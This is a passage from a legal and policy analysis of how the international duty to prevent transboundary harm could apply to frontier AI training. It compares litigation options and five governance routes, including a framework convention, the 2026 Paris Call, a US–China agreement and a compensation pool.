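The strictest reading would prohibit frontier training, because nobody can be certain that a new model will never cause harm abroad. But the same test would close every nuclear power station near a border. This reading also contradicts the Prevention Articles, which assume that a state may permit an activity with a small chance of disaster if it takes suitable precautions. A ban on geoengineering is easier to defend, because some scientists doubt that it can be done without harming other countries.

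Sulyok has two objections to the weakest reading. The ICJ said in 2007 that a state cannot have satisfied a duty to prevent something in which it actively took part, and the Law of the Sea Tribunal demanded much more than an effort to limit side effects. The first objection is strong against a government that deliberately changes the weather, but weaker against one that licenses a training run in the honest belief that the run is safe. For AI, the middle reading is the most convincing, although Sulyok warns that its value depends on detailed standards, which governments negotiate slowly and may weaken.

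She also considers whether the countries that want geoengineering could agree among themselves to permit it. They could not, because a treaty cannot bind states that have not consented to it, and this treaty would oblige those states to accept the damage. The same argument limits what the United States and China could do in a bilateral agreement on AI. They could set a strict standard for each other, but agreeing on a lax one would not reduce their obligations to the other 191 UN members.

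| | Climate change | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many states are sources? | All | None yet, but one would be enough | A few, with more to come |
| Could one source harm every state? | Only slightly, in most cases | Yes | Yes |
| How good is the evidence? | Settled science and visible damage | Computer models of the climate | Disputed forecasts and tests of existing models |
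| What can outsiders observe? | National emissions | Regular flights by spraying aircraft | Large data centres, but little of what happens inside |
| What happens if the activity stops? | The damage stops growing, slowly | After long use, temperatures jump | The danger stops growing, unless copies have spread |

Frontier AI resembles geoengineering more than it resembles climate change, because a single decision in one country could affect everybody and the worst harm lies in the future. A court would have to rule on a risk, since it could not wait for the damage to accumulate and then divide responsibility for it. The ICJ's treatment of shared responsibility therefore matters less for AI than Sulyok's question of whether the duty of prevention can restrain a technology before it does harm.

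The comparison between AI and solar geoengineering fails because companies already earn a great deal from AI, as they do from oil and gas, while nobody yet earns much from dimming the sun. Each government also fears that its rivals will get ahead in AI. In February 2024 African governments refused even to discuss a Swiss proposal for more research on geoengineering, and Switzerland withdrew it. Nobody had deployed that technology, whereas countries that object to frontier AI are opposing an established industry whose products their own citizens use.

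### A claim before a court today

Suppose that state C, which has no AI developers, believes that A is about to license a dangerous training run. If the law is as favourable as the ICJ's opinion suggests, C could ask the judges to declare that A has breached its duties and to order A to carry out a proper assessment, notify and consult other states, and promise not to repeat the breach. The Court said that a state may have to revoke the administrative measures through which it is breaking the law, so C could also ask the judges to order A to cancel the permit. C could request an interim order to halt the run.

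C's greatest obstacle is that no international court can hear a case against a state that has not consented. The Articles on State Responsibility do not address this problem, and *erga omnes* status does not solve it, because a state may have the right to complain about a breach and still have nowhere to take the complaint. The climate treaties have a clause that lets states opt in to settling disputes at the ICJ or by arbitration, but no treaty on frontier AI has one.

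The Marshall Islands' attempt to sue all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014 for failing to negotiate disarmament shows how much consent matters. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so the cases against the other six, including the United States and China, never began. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three too. It found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims, though in the British case the judges split eight to eight and the president's casting vote decided it. C should therefore send A a formal written objection long before it goes to court.

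C could instead sue a source state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Britain, for example, accepts it with some exceptions and is home to Google DeepMind. The Nauru case suggests that Britain could not have the claim dismissed just because American and Chinese companies train similar models. But if DeepMind trained its models in other countries, the judges would first have to decide whether a developer's home state owes the duties of prevention.

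The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, which would not require American or Chinese consent. But the Court took almost 28 months to deliver its climate opinion, long enough for AI developers to release several generations of models, and governments remain free to reject it.

Even with a willing court, C would need evidence, and A and its companies would hold most of it. *Corfu Channel* offers some help. Britain could not prove directly what Albania knew, because the evidence was on Albanian territory. The ICJ held that a state in this position may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, provided that they leave no room for reasonable doubt. It inferred from Albania's close watch on the channel that Albania must have known about the mines. C could similarly use published test results, statements by the company's staff and gaps in A's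 regulations. This evidence might prove that A had not supervised the developer, but it would hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt how dangerous the next model was going to be.

The remaining obstacle is that no harm has occurred yet. Sulyok finds no judgment in which an international court has held that a state violated the preventive side of the duty without material harm, although she and other scholars think such a breach is possible. The ICJ's statements on this are not easy to reconcile. In 2007 it held that a state violates its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. In 2025 it said that the duty to prevent environmental harm arises as soon as there is a risk, and that a state can be responsible even if its conduct causes no damage. The 2025 statement is closer to C's case because it concerns hazardous activities in general, while the 2007 one concerned a particular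 treaty.

C would have the best chance with a procedural claim. Nicaragua won its claim that Costa Rica had failed to carry out an assessment for its road, without proving that the road had caused it significant harm. C would likewise have to prove only that the risk from A's model was serious enough to require an assessment and that A had not carried one out, not that the model was going to cause a catastrophe. But the remedy is weak. Nicaragua received a declaration that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully, and A could respond to a similar declaration by producing an assessment and then licensing the run.

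C can also act without a court. Like any state, it may protest or take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as ending voluntary aid. If A has already committed a breach that injures C, C may suspend some of its own obligations towards A to make A comply. C must first demand that A comply and offer to negotiate, and its response must be proportionate. If C is wrong about the breach, it has broken the law itself. Few exposed states could put much pressure on the United States or China in this way. The Netherlands might be an exception, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

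## What arrangements could carry a duty of prevention for a risk all states share?

State C could protest to A, and perhaps sue it, but C would have no regular way to learn about a training run, question it or get it stopped. To provide one, an arrangement would have to give a voice to states that are exposed to the risk but don't create it, cover several sources of risk at once, settle disputes when talks fail, and keep secrets about how models work from leaking. The five arrangements compared below range from a modest addition to the Articles to a fund that pays victims afterwards.

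### The Articles with an international body

The smallest change would be to keep the Articles as they are and have states send notifications through an international organization, as the ILC's commentaries to Articles 4 and 12 allow. State A would send the organization its assessment of a planned training run. The organization would pass it on to every other government, collect their questions and hold one meeting for all the states that wanted to consult State A.

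This would help most in countries with few AI experts. The organization's staff could read the assessment once for all states and report which dangerous abilities the developer had tested for and which it had missed. They could also compare notifications from different countries and work out the combined risk, which Article 7 does not require any government to do.

Secrets would be easier to protect too. A could show its test results to a dozen vetted specialists instead of sending them to 192 governments. The specialists would check A's estimate of the risk and publish only their conclusion. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work on similar terms, since they have to keep confidential the commercial secrets they learn in nuclear plants.

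The UN already has two bodies that could do part of this work. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each a voice. But the panel writes about AI in general and does not examine individual training runs. The Assembly also confined both bodies to non-military matters. Governments would have to give one of them a new task or create another organization.

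This route's drawback is that A would still decide alone, however many governments objected at the joint meeting. And because the Articles are not a treaty, a government that disliked the procedure could ignore it. Supporters could answer that if the specialists had told A in writing that its assessment left out loss of control, A could hardly claim after a disaster that it had acted with due diligence. The General Assembly could also create a body of specialists by a vote, whereas a treaty would need each source state's consent.

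### A duty that does not depend on a neighbour

The Articles protect people through their governments, so a threatened population has to rely on its own government to complain. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden start with the people at risk rather than their governments. They argue that every state must regulate AI that could cause human extinction, whether or not another state objects.

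The argument has four steps. First, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. Second, it requires states to act rather than merely allowing them to. Third, human rights bodies have made it part of the right to life, so states must protect people from grave threats even when the evidence is uncertain. Fourth, AI may be such a threat, because many experts fear that it is, though others disagree.

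The claim about general law is the least secure. Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety use precaution to protect health. But the professors' own footnotes cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law, and a scholar who thought precaution applied only to the environment. The rest of the argument can stand without this claim, because human rights bodies have adopted precaution in their own field even though its status in general law is unsettled.

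Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution creates a duty. The Rio Declaration's wording removes an excuse for delay but does not clearly require anyone to act. The jurist James Crawford thought the principle could be read as a justification for regulating. The seabed chamber's 2011 opinion supports reading it as a duty, because the opinion treats disregarding plausible risks as a failure of due diligence.

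Even the weaker reading would be useful to exposed states. If C banned a foreign model it thought dangerous and the exporter's government complained under trade law, C could rely on respected scientists with a minority view. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body allowed this in a 2001 dispute about asbestos.

Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that their models are safe before selling them, because developers hold most of the information. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ declined to infer such a reversal from precaution. A requirement to prove safety before sale would also come too late if a developer lost control of a model during training.

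Critics object that the benefits of AI are certain while the catastrophe is speculative. John McGinnis, an American law professor, draws on Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle to argue against regulating AI for existential risk now. But Sunstein favoured a large margin of safety where a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, and those conditions fit the disagreement about AI quite well.

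The claim about the right to life is stronger, though it has gaps. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes, but those dangers were local and well understood. In 1997 the same court ruled against people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger.

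*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), which the professors also cite, is less helpful than it looks. The Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away, but it did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because the government still had time to protect them. A complaint about a model that nobody has trained yet could fail for the same reason.

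If the duty exists, a government cannot meet it with voluntary measures. European judges have required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to make practical safety measures compulsory. American policy would fall short of this. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes an executive order of June 2026 that told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing. In September, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), President Trump convened chief executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

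A duty based on the right to life binds every source state separately, so none has to wait for a complaint, and it covers the source state's own people, whom the Articles leave out. Druzin and colleagues add that human rights courts and committees already exist, so victims would not need a new forum. But such a duty helps least against the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. Neither belongs to the European court's system, and China has never ratified the treaty that the Human Rights Committee monitors. The United States has ratified it, but does not let individuals complain to the Committee and has long denied that the treaty protects people abroad.

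Coordination is also a problem, because ten governments could each meet their own duty while the combined risk stayed far too high. The professors reply that precaution includes cooperation, and they cite the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Britain and Ireland to exchange information about a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. But the tribunal did not grant Ireland's request to stop the plant from opening. A similar order could make rival AI powers talk, though it would not settle how to divide a limit on training among them. The duty would still support any of the other routes, since no international agreement on AI will work unless each government has a law that lets it stop a developer.

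### A framework convention on AI

A framework convention is a treaty that governments write in stages. The 1992 climate convention, for example, set out aims and general duties, created a regular conference of its members, and left details such as emission targets to later agreements, often called protocols. Villalobos and Maas argued for a similar convention on AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024).

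Governments can join such a treaty before they agree on everything. Villalobos and Maas thought that without one, two rival treaties might emerge. The United States and its allies would make one about the safety of models, and China might lead countries of the Global South in another about sharing the benefits of AI and strictly limiting its risks. A single convention could combine these aims. This would give countries with no AI industry some bargaining power, because they could support strict safety rules in return for access to computing power.

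The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, but Villalobos and Maas point out that it makes exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a company deploys its system. The last exception would cover most training runs.

The usual objection to framework conventions is that the important provisions come late, in separate agreements. The table shows how long after their parent conventions some of these agreements entered into force.

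| Convention | Later agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

AI developers could release dozens of models in ten years. The ozone agreement shows that delay is not inevitable, and the ozone problem resembles AI in one respect, because a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals. But those companies could develop and sell substitutes, whereas a frontier developer has no obvious substitute for its next model.

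Villalobos and Maas would reduce the delay with a hybrid treaty. The first text would contain firm duties, and a way to verify them, wherever states already agreed. It would also list the protocols that had to follow, perhaps with deadlines, and reward compliance with access to markets or to the benefits of AI. Similarly, under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

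One of their examples of common ground was a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead. It is now a weak example, because companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own and few governments would want to ban those.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework within a year and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The framework could start with an agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

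Exposed states were prominent at this summit. Guterres wanted countries exposed to the technology to have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, and urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

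A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Governments agreed on a treaty for early notification of nuclear accidents in five months, but only after Chernobyl, and its subject was much narrower. The call also leaves negotiators to settle the hardest question, which is what "independent oversight" means. It could be anything from published reviews to a power to refuse permits.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed a narrower compact in July. As the Geneva Centre for Security Policy describes it, the compact would cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and far more capable than earlier models. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all use thresholds near the lower figure. This similarity is useful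 because governments must agree which training runs count before they can notify each other of them. But the compact relies on testing models before release, and the danger may begin before those tests. Its sponsors also reject centralized regulation.

Neither proposal lets governments decide collectively how much training is safe. A convention could allow this by borrowing the Montreal Protocol's majority votes, and it could adopt the Rabat resolution's duty to notify all states. The source states would fear being outvoted by countries with no AI industry, so the convention could require a majority of source states as well as a majority of exposed ones. But if the United States and China were the only source states, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is both.

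### The Paris Call

Some governments have started to agree on common standards without a treaty. On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The declaration was open to others, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. This later version lists nine companies and omits Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both lists.

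The signers promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers will disclose the known risks of their models and keep the means to shut them down, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns.

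These promises come closest to the assessment in Article 7 and the emergency warning in Article 17. They omit the steps in between, so no signer has to notify other governments before a training run, wait for their replies or consult them. The declaration sets no deadlines, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate", and the signers agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

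The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters that need immediate results. The Canadian version does not mention it there, and neither version explains who would verify what.

The American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either, but OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the declaration covers two of the leading American developers. Companies can make promises much faster than states can conclude treaties. But Sierra Leone could not use international law to hold an American company to its promise, and it has no agreement with the American government to rely on instead.

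### An agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China are the main sources of frontier AI, so a single agreement between them would cover most of the danger. In May 2026, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Bessent announced that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

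Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent also described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

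These announcements do not oblige either government to assess, license or limit a training run for the other's sake. The protocol on terrorists concerns misuse, which both governments can oppose without slowing their own developers.

A fuller agreement could reduce the risk considerably. Suppose there are five sources with a 1% risk each, four of them in the United States and China. If an agreement halved the risk from those four, the combined risk would fall from 4.9% to 3.0%. Persuading the fifth source to halve its risk too would lower the total only to 2.5%. Two governments can also monitor each other more easily than 193 can, and each can threaten to resume training if the other cheats. Each would have to share sensitive information with only one other country, although that is the country it would least like to share it with.

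Exposed states would get much of this benefit without any say in it. C would be safer, but it could not ask for a stricter limit, see the assessments or object if the two governments relaxed the rules to help their industries. The two governments might also accept a risk because they alone expected to profit from it.

The two governments could partly answer this objection by opening their agreement to other states. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere began as a deal among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They opened it to every state within days of signing, and most joined, which reduced the fallout reaching people far from any test site. But each of the three original parties could block any amendment, and France and China refused to join and kept testing bombs in the atmosphere for years. Developers might move their training to countries outside an AI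 agreement, so the two governments would also have to control where advanced chips went.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy similarly argues for starting with something narrow, noting that the rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from practical first steps. The aviation comparison is less encouraging than it seems, because airlines needed permission to fly over other countries and those countries therefore had to be involved in making the rules, whereas the United States and China can train models without asking C for anything.

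### A compensation pool

The other routes try to prevent harm, but some harm will occur anyway. Tran identifies parts that a compensation scheme might contain, but does not propose a finished one. Strict liability would make a company pay without proof that it was at fault, and another rule could direct all claims to one responsible company. A common fund would pay when that company could not.

Nuclear power provides the closest model. American companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because an accident could cost more than they owned, so in 1957 Congress required them to buy private insurance and backed it with public money. In Europe, the Paris Convention makes a reactor's operator liable for accidents regardless of fault. Its members must provide at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together,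 or €1.5 billion in all.

A pool would suit a risk with several sources, because victims would not have to prove which model or government was to blame. If hostile software disabled a hospital in C, the hospital could claim from the pool whether the model came from A or B. The hospital might not need a working court either. COVAX, the programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had a scheme that compensated people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, even in conflict zones. Signers of the Paris Call accept that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders, but they did not promise any money.

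Tran sees several difficulties. Public money could cover the losses while companies kept the profits, which is harder to justify for commercial AI than for vaccines. Countries with little capital might be unable to afford the compulsory contributions. A reactor has one operator with large assets, whereas a small company in a poor country may have adapted the AI model that did the damage. Governments could direct claims to the original developer, which can afford insurance but may have no control over what others do with weights it has published. The prospect of such claims might at least make the developer think harder before publishing them.

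For a shared risk, the most important limit of insurance is that money cannot repair irreversible harm. Suppose a developer bought €1.5 billion of cover against a catastrophe with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring. The expected payout would be €150,000, and a premium based on that would be far too small to influence a company that spends billions on training. If a smaller disaster did $90 billion of damage, the same cover would pay for only about 2% of it.

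A pool might also prevent some of the accidents that insurers expect to pay for, because insurers inspect what they insure. But a cap on payments leaves them little reason to care how far the damage exceeds it. Governments could instead charge developers in advance, in proportion to the whole expected harm, and spend the money on inspections and safety research. A run with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone has about 800,000 expected deaths outside the source state. Even at $1 million per death, the charge would be $800 billion, which would amount to a ban. But governments would first have to agree on the probability, and the developer's home state would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower one.

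### The five routes compared

In the table, "a decision when talks fail" means a binding decision on whether a training run may go ahead, one that the state of origin cannot make alone.

| Route | Voice for exposed states | Cover for several sources | Decision when talks fail | Protection of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with an international body | Yes, through questions and a joint meeting | Partly, if the body compares all notifications | No | Good, if only vetted staff see the details |
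| Each state's own duty | Only through complaints to courts and committees | Yes, but each source separately | Rarely, and only where a court has jurisdiction | Good, since regulators need not send details abroad |
| Framework convention | Yes, a seat for every member | Yes, if a protocol sets a shared limit | Only if members accept majority votes | Depends on the rules for inspection |
| US–China agreement | No, unless the two open it to others | The two main source states only | No, since either can refuse | Few people see it, but they work for a rival |
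| Compensation pool | Only as claimants after the harm | Yes, if all developers contribute | No | Fairly good, if insurers keep it confidential |
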